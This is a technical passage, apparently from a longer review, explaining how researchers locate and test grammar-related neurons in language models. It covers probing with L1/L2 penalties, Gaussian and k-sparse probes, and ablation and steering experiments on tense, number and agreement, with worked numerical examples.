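The method of Dalvi and colleagues begins by running the model on labelled text and recording the vector of activations z_i for each word i. A logistic regression then gives the word a probability for each label l:

P(l | z_i) = exp(θ_l · z_i) / Σ exp(θ_l′ · z_i), summed over all labels l′

Here θ_l is a list of weights for label l, with one weight per neuron. Training looks for the weights that minimise

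loss = −Σ log P(l_i | z_i) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is small when the correct labels l_i get high probabilities. The other two terms, L1 and L2, penalise large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. Statisticians call this combination elastic-net regularisation. L1 pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, so weights that contribute little end up at or near zero. L2 pulls each weight in proportion to its size, so it shrinks large weights a lot and small ones hardly at all.

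The two penalties have very different effects on neurons that are nearly identical. Suppose neurons J and K both have an activation of 1 on past-tense verbs and 0 on other verbs, and the probe calculates

score = a·J + b·K − 2

P(past tense) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Any positive weights with a + b = 4 give past-tense verbs a probability of 0.88 and other verbs a probability of 0.12. The first term of the loss is therefore the same for all of them, but the penalties differ:

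| Weight on J | Weight on K | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With L1 alone, the three rows have the same penalty, so a tiny difference between the neurons decides which one gets the weight. If K's activation on past-tense verbs is 1.01 instead of 1, a weight of 3.96 on K has the same effect as a weight of 4 on J but a smaller penalty, so K gets all the weight and J gets none. If J is the neuron with 1.01, J gets all the weight. Both neurons track the past tense perfectly in either case, but one ranks first and the other last. In the first case, L2 would divide the weight almost equally, with 1.98 for J and 2.00 for K.

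Dividing the weight also changes the ranking. Suppose a third neuron carries separate information about tense and gets a weight of 3. It ranks below K under L1, but above both J and K under L2. If there were ten near-copies of J, L2 would give each a weight of about 0.4, so a neuron can rank lower just because the model has many others like it.

Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties because they expected some concepts to depend on single specialised neurons and others on groups. They set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, having found that values below 0.0001 made little difference to accuracy. According to Sajjad and colleagues, the classifier that Radford and colleagues used to find their sentiment cell had only the L1 penalty. L1 tends to concentrate weight on a few neurons anyway, so the better evidence for that cell is that a threshold on it alone classified sentiment almost as well as using all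 4,096 units.

To rank neurons for one label, the method sorts them by the absolute value of their weights. To rank them for a whole set of labels, it starts with a small percentage of each label's total weight and lists the top neurons that together account for it. It then raises the percentage step by step and adds any new neurons to the list. Suppose a probe has these weights:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
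|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Plural | 1 | 0 | −6 | 3 |

The absolute weights add up to 10 in each row. At 50%, neuron 1 is enough for past tense and neuron 3 is enough for plural, so these two go on the list first. At 80%, past tense also requires neuron 2 and plural requires neuron 4.

The ranking ignores signs, so a neuron can rank near the top because of negative values. One neuron in an English-to-French translation model had high positive values on third-person present-tense verbs and strongly negative values on what Dalvi and colleagues call past-tense verbs. However, "misappropriated" in their example is a past participle, so the neuron may respond more to the word's form than to its tense.

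### Few neurons for months, many for nouns

For each label, Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons in their LSTM translation models that made up 25% of the total weight. Open-class categories (those that readily gain new words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) needed several dozen neurons each. Question adverbs such as "when" and the full stop needed fewer than ten, and the names of months needed only a couple. The ten words that most strongly activated one of the month neurons were the names of nine months and "presidential".

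To check the ranking, they set all but 10% of the neurons to zero and measured the probe's accuracy. They also trained new probes on the same 10%. These are the results for English part-of-speech tags in the translation model:

| Neurons kept | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The original probe did much better with the top neurons than with the bottom ones, as it should if the ranking is right. But the new probe reached 80.6% with the bottom neurons, so part-of-speech information was spread widely through the model. A low rank means that the original probe relied little on a neuron, but the neuron may still have information about part of speech.

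A baseline that gave each word its most frequent tag, without using any activations, was correct 91.6% of the time. The full probe was only 1.9 percentage points better. This small gap is one reason later studies added control tasks to check whether a probe had merely memorised words.

Durrani and colleagues extended the method to BERT, to XLNet (a transformer of the same size with a different training task), and to a recurrent model called ELMo and its transformer version. They combined the activations of all layers into one long vector, so the neurons were mostly residual-stream dimensions in the transformers. To choose λ₁ and λ₂ automatically, they calculated

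S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_λ)

where A_top and A_bottom are the accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons, A_none is the accuracy without penalties, and A_λ is the accuracy with the penalties being tested. A high S means that the ranking separates useful neurons from useless ones and that the penalties cost little accuracy.

They then trained new probes on the top-ranked neurons, adding 1% at a time, until accuracy was within half a percentage point of a probe that used all the neurons. They did this for four tasks, including semantic tagging, which labels words with classes such as "location"; chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases; and supertagging, which gives each word a detailed label for how it combines with the words around it.

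| Task | Number of labels | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tagging | 73 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Supertagging | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax depends on more neurons than the properties of single words do. The number of labels can't fully explain this, because chunking has the fewest labels but needed more neurons than part of speech. However, dividing the number of BERT neurons each task needed by its number of labels gives about 9 per label for part of speech, 45 for chunking and 1.2 for supertagging, so the tasks rank differently by neurons per label than by total neurons.

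The penalties also differed in strength. For BERT, λ₁ was 0.001 for part of speech and 0.00001 for supertagging, and the weaker penalty would tend to spread the supertagging weights over more neurons. The figures also depend on the cut-off. When the team accepted a loss of two percentage points instead of half a point, BERT's total for supertagging fell from 1,500 to 698.

It also helps to compare the top-ranked neurons with random ones. When all but 20% of BERT's neurons were set to zero, the part-of-speech probe had an accuracy of 90% if the top neurons were kept and 28% if random ones were kept. For supertagging, the accuracies were 75% and 71%. Calling BERT's top-ranked supertagging neurons "syntax neurons" would therefore be misleading, since a random fifth of the model did almost as well.

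Within a task, the results for individual labels resembled those for LSTMs. Interjections and the particle "to" needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns in all four models. Each label used fewer neurons in XLNet than in the other models. XLNet's totals were about the same as BERT's, so its neurons were less often shared between labels.

### Which layers the neurons came from

In most of the models, neurons for part-of-speech and semantic tagging came mainly from lower layers, and those for supertagging came mainly from the final layers. In BERT, every layer contributed, but the middle layers contributed most to semantic tagging and the final layers most to supertagging. Individual labels didn't always follow the pattern for their task. For example, foreign words are a part-of-speech label, but their neurons were mostly in or near the final layer in all four models.

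Earlier studies trained a separate probe on each layer and compared the probes' accuracies. By that method, layer 1 of the transformer version of ELMo was best for part of speech, but layers 2 and 3 were almost as good. Durrani and colleagues instead trained one probe on all layers together. Layer 1 then stood out clearly, which they consider a sharper result.

The example of J and K suggests another explanation. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the same dimension can have similar values in neighbouring layers. A probe with an L1 penalty might then use one layer and ignore another that carries almost the same information. The L2 penalty reduces this effect but may not remove it. Separate probes for each layer show where a concept is available, while a joint probe shows which layers it used when all of them were available to it.

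### When a large weight misleads

A neuron's weight also depends on the scale of its activations, so scale can raise or lower its rank. Suppose one neuron ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10. The second needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the probe's score, so it will rank lower if the probe uses both. But if the two carry the same information, the second may rank higher, because the penalties are lower when the probe relies on the neuron that needs less weight. Sajjad and colleagues recommend z-normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation before training.

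Even after normalisation, a probe that calculates G − H gives the two neurons weights of almost the same size, although H is useful only because it cancels out formality in G. Someone who read only the ranking might call H a past-tense neuron, even though its activation isn't correlated with the past tense. A single-neuron score such as correlation would reveal the mistake.

### The Gaussian probe

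One way to avoid relying on weights is to test how well a probe predicts the concept from a small group of neurons alone. Ideally, a researcher would train a new probe for every possible group, but there are far too many. Even a greedy search, which adds the best remaining neuron at each step, would require training more than 37,000 probes to choose 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, reduce this to a single fit. For each value v of an attribute, such as past or present tense, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to the vectors h of the words with that value:

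p(h | v) = N(h; μ_v, Σ_v)

The vector μ_v contains the mean of every dimension, and the matrix Σ_v contains their variances and covariances. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value for a new word:

p(v | h) = p(v) p(h | v) / Σ p(v′) p(h | v′), summed over all values v′

The useful property of a Gaussian is that any subset of its dimensions is also Gaussian. To test only dimensions 4 and 9, one takes their two means, two variances and one covariance from the full fit and ignores everything else. No further training is necessary. The search then works as follows:

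1. Test each dimension alone on held-out words, and keep the one that gives the correct values the highest log-probability.
2. Test each remaining dimension together with those already chosen, and add the best one.
3. Repeat until the group has 50 dimensions.

Choosing by log-probability amounts to choosing by mutual information. If V is the attribute's value and H the word's vector, mutual information is the uncertainty about V minus the uncertainty that remains once H is known:

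MI = H(V) − H(V | H)

The probe's average −log₂ p(v | h) on held-out words is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. Subtracting it from H(V) gives a lower limit on MI. For example, if past and present are equally common, H(V) is 1 bit. If the probe gives the correct tense a probability of 0.8 for every verb, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.32 bits, so the chosen dimensions carry at least 0.68 bits of information about tense. Dividing MI by H(V) makes different attributes comparable.

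Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prefer normalised mutual information to accuracy because it accounts for uneven labels. In Latin, their probe's accuracy averaged slightly over 65% across the attributes they tested, but always guessing the most common value also gave 65%. The normalised mutual information was close to zero.

They applied the method to 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT and vectors from fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. On average, about 35 BERT dimensions were enough to capture most of the available information about an attribute, compared with about 10 for fastText. Part of this difference is due to BERT's longer vectors, since 35 of its 768 dimensions is 4.6% and 10 of fastText's 300 is 3.3%. With only two dimensions, fastText had a normalised mutual information of 0.306, about twice BERT's. With 50, the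 gap was 0.053.

In English, two BERT dimensions largely separated past-tense from present-tense verbs, though the test included only words with a tense. This count can't be compared directly with the 400 BERT neurons for part of speech, because Durrani and colleagues looked for a single group of neurons, from any layer, that would work for all 44 labels.

The method assumes that activations with the same label follow a Gaussian distribution, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to be true. Where the assumption fails, the probe underestimates the mutual information. In some cases, the estimate fell as they added dimensions. True mutual information can't fall this way, so they reported the best estimate for any subset found so far. The assumption would probably fit hidden MLP neurons less well, because many of them are close to zero on most tokens and high on a few.

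Near-copies also remain a problem, because once the search has chosen K, adding J improves the prediction very little, so J may never be selected. The order of selection shows how much each dimension adds to the ones before it, not how well each matches the concept alone. The greedy search can also miss a pair of neurons that are informative together but useless separately, because adding either one alone doesn't improve the prediction.

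A follow-up, *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), also selects neurons by how well the probe performs rather than by the size of its weights. It compares probes by their estimates of mutual information, but acknowledges that this doesn't directly measure the real goal of finding the parts of a model that encode a property.

### Limiting the probe to k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues directly limit the probe to at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, the goal is to find the single neuron that best predicts the concept. Increasing k shows how much better a group of neurons predicts it. The number of possible groups grows quickly with k. One layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 hidden MLP neurons, which form about 134 million possible pairs.

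The team therefore worked in stages. For each concept and layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means, used one of several methods to choose k of these, and trained a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the average F1 on held-out text, using the best layer for each model and concept:

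| How they chose the neurons | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Mutual information, one neuron at a time | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Weights of a probe with an L1 penalty | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Choosing neurons by L1 weights was slightly worse than the other non-random methods when picking one neuron but slightly better when picking eight. This makes sense because the weights come from a probe that uses many neurons together. These gaps are small, but the difference of means took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 53 for optimal sparse probing.

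Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can prove it has found the best group of k neurons for its loss function. The algorithm considered only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means, so it would never consider a neuron like H, whose difference of means is zero. It also often ran out of time before completing the proof. The guarantee is still useful because Antverg and Belinkov had warned that a probe's accuracy can reflect the quality of the classifier as well as the quality of the ranking.

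Single neurons worked best for identifying the context of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues found hidden MLP neurons that fired almost only in French text, in Go code, or in US patent documents. A neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fired on "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. These neurons were mostly in middle layers. The match wasn't perfect, since the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons didn't fire in comments.

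For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", the probes found many neurons in early layers that separated the compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers use combinations of such neurons because there are far more common phrases than neurons.

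Prefixes and suffixes were also hard to match with a few neurons, although a probe that used all the neurons did fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, already contains information about its prefix or suffix. A search for a neuron that matches the ending "-ed" could therefore fail even in a model that has a good past-tense neuron.

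Model size made little difference to how many neurons a probe needed for part of speech, but larger models tended to represent programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons. For some other concepts, larger models seemed to use several neurons, each more specialised, where a small model used one.

A group of neurons may identify a concept much better than any one of them for several reasons. The neurons may be polysemantic, like those for "social security". They may each respond to one part of a broad concept, as when the team found that neurons for different sports together identified athletes. Or the concept may be a combination, such as "living female footballer", which a probe could recognise from one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing football. If only one neuron in the group fires on each example, a broad concept is the most likely explanation, but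 this check doesn't distinguish between the other two.

A k-sparse probe also leaves out near-copies of the neurons it chooses, because a second copy adds nothing to its predictions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and repeating the search, which would find J after K in the earlier example. Researchers have since used k-sparse probes to compare neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders.

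### How a random group compares

Later work has confirmed that grammatical information is easy to find in language models, but has made it less clear that this information is confined to special neurons. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports that 85% of 147 probing studies recovered syntactic information, with similar rates for different kinds of syntax. However, most of this research used probes to compare layers, so it provides little evidence about individual neurons.

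*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used an L1 penalty to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of a model's neurons, then trained a new probe on them with an L2 penalty to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. About ten neurons were enough for the probe to work well, but small random groups also worked, on average over 30 draws. The selected neurons had the largest advantage over random ones when the groups were smallest.

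Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern. The best single neuron's F1 was 0.26 higher than a random neuron's, but the gap was only 0.15 for groups of eight. A probe's success with a few neurons is therefore evidence of a localised concept only to the extent that it outperforms probes on random groups of the same size.

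## What happens to a model's grammar when the neurons are changed?

A probe can predict tense from a group of neurons even if the language model doesn't use them. To find out whether the model uses a neuron, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model is running and check what happens to the output. When Dalvi and colleagues zeroed neurons to check their part-of-speech ranking, they measured the probe's accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether the model uses those neurons. Testing the model requires measuring its own predictions, such as whether it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet" after "The boy near the cars".

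### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation at one value, so that it no longer carries information. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some body of text. Researchers can also push a neuron towards the value it usually has for a different concept, such as present tense instead of past. This is often called steering.

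A hidden MLP neuron with activation a adds aw to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's column of the down-projection W₂. Replacing a with another value v therefore changes the stream by

(v − a)w

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on past-tense verbs and 1 on all other tokens. If 5% of tokens are past-tense verbs, the neuron's mean activation is 1.1.

| New value | Change at a past-tense verb | Change at any other token |
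|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −3w | −w |
| 1.1 (mean ablation) | −1.9w | +0.1w |
| 3 (push towards past tense) | none | +2w |

Zero ablation changes the stream at every token, including the 95% that aren't past-tense verbs. During training, the later layers adapted to a neuron that always adds at least w, so removing w may harm the model for reasons unrelated to tense. Mean ablation mostly avoids this problem here because it hardly changes the stream at tokens that aren't past-tense verbs.

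But a neuron's mean can be a value that it never takes in normal use. A neuron that is +3 on half of the tokens and −3 on the other half has a mean of 0. Fixing a thousand neurons at their means also produces a combination of activations that no real sentence would. Copying a neuron's value from another real sentence, as Huang and colleagues did with years, at least guarantees that each value is normal on its own.

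A model may use a neuron even if ablating it has no effect, because other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose neurons J and K are both at 1 after a plural subject and at 0 after a singular one, and the model chooses a plural verb whenever their sum is above 0.5. Zeroing either one still leaves a sum of 1 after a plural subject, so the model chooses correctly. Zeroing both makes it choose a singular verb every time. Someone who tested only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

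A large enough push on one neuron can outweigh the effect of its backup neurons, so a successful push is evidence that the neuron can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

### Two number units in an LSTM

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues tested how individual units affect subject-verb agreement. They used a model with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested the model on invented sentences, with 600 for each combination of sentence structure and grammatical number. The model passed if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

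Two units stood out: number 776 for plural subjects and number 988 for singular ones. The table shows their effects on accuracy.

| Sentence | Unit set to zero | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets … | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet … | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet … | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| The boy near the car greets … | 988 | 99.2% | fell by less than 10 points |
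| The boy greets … | 988 | 100% | fell by less than 10 points |

Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose disabling consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the hard sentences, in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. Disabling 776 had no large effect after singular subjects, and disabling 988 had no large effect after plural ones. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy, because it should have affected sentences with both kinds of subject.

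The choice of test sentences also mattered. On a collection of natural sentences of mixed difficulty, zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so researchers using only that collection would have missed 988, the singular unit.

The model still handled easy sentences after losing either unit, so it must have had another source of information about number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the other units and found that it could recover the subject's number just after the subject. Around the second noun, the probe's AUROC fell to about zero, which means its predictions were reversed, because these units carried the number of the most recent noun. The team identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Zeroing all ten reduced accuracy on easy sentences significantly more than zeroing a random group of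 ten, based on 1,000 such groups.

The connections between units also explain how units 776 and 988 keep the subject's number when other nouns come between the subject and the verb. An LSTM cell keeps its old value when its gate f is near 1 and its gate i is near 0. Unit 1150, found in a search for units that predict how deeply a word is embedded in the sentence's structure, stays high from the subject to the verb and then drops. It has exceptionally positive weights to the f gates of both number units and exceptionally negative weights to their i gates, so new nouns barely change the number units' values while unit 1150 is high.

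### Steering a translation

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, pushed neurons in LSTM translation models towards other values. To change the tense of a verb in an English-to-Spanish translation, they looked in the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence. They chose the neurons that best predicted the tense of the corresponding Spanish word, then set them to

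α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation for the original property, μ₂ is its mean for the new property, and β sets the strength of the change. With β = −1, the neuron is set to its mean for the new property. If the means are −0.4 for past and 0.4 for present, changing past to present with β = −2 sets the neuron to 1.2, well beyond its usual value for the present tense.

They counted a change as successful if the corresponding word in the new translation had the desired property. These are the best results:

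| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing more neurons didn't help change number or gender, which Bau and colleagues suspect are spread over more of the model. Many of the failed attempts to change tense removed it instead. In 25% of the attempts to change past to present and 42% of the attempts to change present to past, the English verb no longer corresponded to any Spanish word with a tense.

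When tense changes succeeded most often, BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by about two points. Larger changes to the neurons can do much more harm. For "The interested parties", a small change turned "Las partes interesadas" into the singular "La parte interesada". A larger one produced "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but meaningless.

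Another of the paper's hand-picked examples shows that zero isn't a neutral value. The model originally translated "supported" in "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into Spanish as "apoyó". Setting a tense neuron to −3 changed this to the imperfect "apoyaba", and setting it to 0 changed it to "apoya", meaning "supports". So zero ablation of this neuron would turn the past into the present instead of removing information about tense.

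### Specific damage and general damage

If ablating neurons makes a model worse at processing text in general, it will make more grammatical mistakes even if those neurons have no specific role in grammar. The usual control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons. But if the search favours neurons with large effects, ablating the neurons it finds will increase mistakes more than ablating random ones, even if those effects have little to do with grammar.

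This problem affects a study of parts of speech in Llama 3 8B. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the prediction with integrated gradients:

contribution = ā ∫ P′(γā) dγ, for γ from 0 to 1

Here ā is the neuron's actual value, P(a) is the probability of the predicted category when the neuron is set to a, and P′ is the slope of P. The formula raises the neuron from zero to its actual value and adds up the changes in probability along the way. If only one neuron changes, the integral is exactly

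P(ā) − P(0)

which is the probability that the model would lose through zero ablation. The search therefore already selects neurons by what zeroing them should do.

The team kept the 5,228 neurons (1.1% of the total) that often contributed strongly and whose counts differed significantly from what the mix of categories would predict. They then disabled these neurons and checked, using 200 sentences per category, how often the next word changed to a different part of speech.

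| Original part of speech | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected neurons clearly affect the model's predictions. They may not be specific to grammar, though, because a damaged model that produced unrelated words would often change the part of speech too. Saki Norouzi and colleagues also appear to have disabled the neurons for all four categories together. If so, the results don't show whether the verb neurons affect verbs more than nouns.

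*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* uses a stricter control, which matches the amount of general damage instead of the number of neurons. In each layer of three models, the researchers took the 1% of hidden MLP neurons whose pre-activation distributions differed most from a bell curve. They chose these neurons without grammatical labels and replaced all their negative pre-activations with zero. For comparison, they did the same to the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, adding neurons until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by a similar amount. This took about 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

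Only the 1% intervention caused large drops on grammar tests. In Llama, the larger intervention did more harm on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, raising the average error by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the 1% intervention. The paper calls this a double dissociation. If one intervention were a stronger version of the other, it should have done more harm on both kinds of test. On one test of truthfulness, the 1% intervention did more harm, raising the error by 5 points, compared with 2 for the larger one.

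These neurons support a fairly broad range of grammar. Changing them in Llama's early layers increased errors most in subject-verb agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can fill in), and had smaller effects on other constructions. To show that a neuron is specific to the past tense, researchers would need to compare its effect on tense with its effect on other grammatical concepts. If zeroing some neurons reduced accuracy by 20 points on tense and 19 on plural number, it would be misleading to call them "past-tense neurons".

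*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports causal evidence that models use largely separate components for hierarchical grammars, whose rules depend on how words form phrases, and linear grammars, whose rules depend on word positions.

Researchers need to make any of these comparisons on sentences they didn't use to select the neurons, for the same reason that alignment scores need held-out text.

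### Sixty-seven grammatical phenomena in seven models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied ablation to a much wider range of grammar. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 phenomena in English. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ very little, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

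Their units were residual-stream dimensions at the output of every layer, of which GPT-2 XL has 76,800. For each phenomenon, they took a unit's activation at the last token of every sentence, removed the sign, and compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and s₁² are the mean and variance for the n₁ grammatical sentences, and m₂, s₂² and n₂ are the corresponding values for the ungrammatical ones. The units chosen for that phenomenon were the 1% with the highest t.

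This search looks for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, not for units that track a concept such as plural or past tense. A unit that tracked the subject's number perfectly might therefore not qualify. The search can also miss a unit that separates the two kinds of sentence, because it removes the sign of the activations. A unit at +2 on every grammatical sentence and −2 on every ungrammatical one would have a difference of zero.

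Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran the search separately on two halves of the sentences to see whether it finds the same units each time. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units on average across the seven models, depending on the phenomenon. Two random sets would share about 1%. When the team ran the search on only grammatical sentences, with half randomly labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%.

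BLiMP's sentences are automatically generated, so the two halves resemble each other more than two samples of ordinary text would. The units also overlapped with those from three other benchmarks significantly more than expected by chance, so they are less likely to be specific to BLiMP.

For the ablation test, the team used half of the sentences to find units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. They compared the result with the effect of zeroing random units, repeating the random choice four times. The main test zeroed 1% of units, and they repeated it with smaller and larger percentages and with a version of mean ablation.

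| Intervention | Drop with selected units | Drop with random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero 0.5% of units | 5.34 points | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| Zero 1% of units | 7.61 points | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Zero 5% of units | 15.17 points | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| Set 1% of units to a shared mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 | 2.06 |

In the main test, changing the selected units did over four times as much damage as changing random ones, but the difference was small when 5% of units were changed. One possible reason is that some units are vital to the model whatever the task, and a larger random set is more likely to include them. If each of 30 layers had one such unit, a random 1% of all units would have about a 26% chance of including at least one, and a random 5% about a 79% chance.

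The mean ablation is also unusual because the team set every ablated unit to a single mean, calculated over all units in all layers, rather than to the unit's own mean. In five of the models, this mean was almost exactly zero, so the intervention was nearly the same as zero ablation. The larger effect of random units therefore probably comes mainly from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. We still don't know how much accuracy the models would lose if each ablated unit were set to its own mean.

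The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the drops after zeroing the selected 1%:

| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3 3B | 5.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be 3.9 points instead of 7.6. In DeepSeek, the effects were inconsistent across phenomena. The test can't show whether DeepSeek relied on other units or had backups for the selected ones.

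Across the 67 phenomena, the team found no significant relationship between the overlap of the units found in the two halves and the damage from ablating them. High overlap means that the units respond reliably to errors in a construction, but the damage depends on how much the rest of the model uses their activations. Antverg and Belinkov's distinction between encoded and used information applies here too.

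### Shared units for agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the units selected for different phenomena. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, whereas if a model had a general grammar module, the same units should be selected for every phenomenon. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52.

The clearest groups were the three kinds of agreement, which are subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement (as in "those horses") and anaphor agreement (which links words such as "himself" to the noun they refer to). On average, two determiner-noun phenomena shared 69% of their units, two subject-verb phenomena shared 40%, and two anaphor phenomena shared 23%. Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23%, while agreement phenomena shared only 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena.

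The team searched the attention and MLP outputs separately and found agreement units mainly in the MLP outputs. This is compatible with the work of Arora and colleagues, who found hidden MLP neurons for agreement in Llama. Constructions that often link distant words, such as questions in which "what" stands for a missing object, had more units in the attention outputs.

The agreement units may also respond to more than grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced one noun or verb in each grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. They then searched for units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3% on average. That is less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, as they point out, but more than the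 6% to 8% that agreement shares with other grammar. A unit's response to an agreement error may therefore partly be a response to an unexpected word.

In Gemma, the sharing extends across languages. Agreement phenomena in English and Russian had an average overlap of 10%, compared with 2.2% for English and Chinese. For subject-verb number agreement in 57 languages, the overlap was higher between languages with more similar grammar. In a set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton.

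However, different kinds of agreement may share units without depending on them. The main ablations tested each set of units on its own phenomenon. One could test whether agreement depends on shared units by zeroing the units for determiner-noun agreement and checking whether subject-verb agreement suffers more than an unrelated construction. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the shared units needs further causal tests.

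They also describe an earlier measure, the syntactic sensitivity index, which compares concepts as part of the search. It scores how strongly a unit distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon, relative to other phenomena. A unit that responded equally to every kind of error would do well in a t-test for each of them but would score low on the index. Ablating units with a high index increased perplexity on grammatical sentences. This is evidence that the model uses those units, but the increase could also come from general damage.

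Other work tests for shared mechanisms with activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the model's processing of another. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka patched attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) and whole MLP blocks. They found that different constructions share a highly localised mechanism for filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" and the missing object in "what she bought". A single MLP block contains thousands of hidden neurons, so these results don't show whether the constructions share individual neurons.

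### The same behaviour at different points in training

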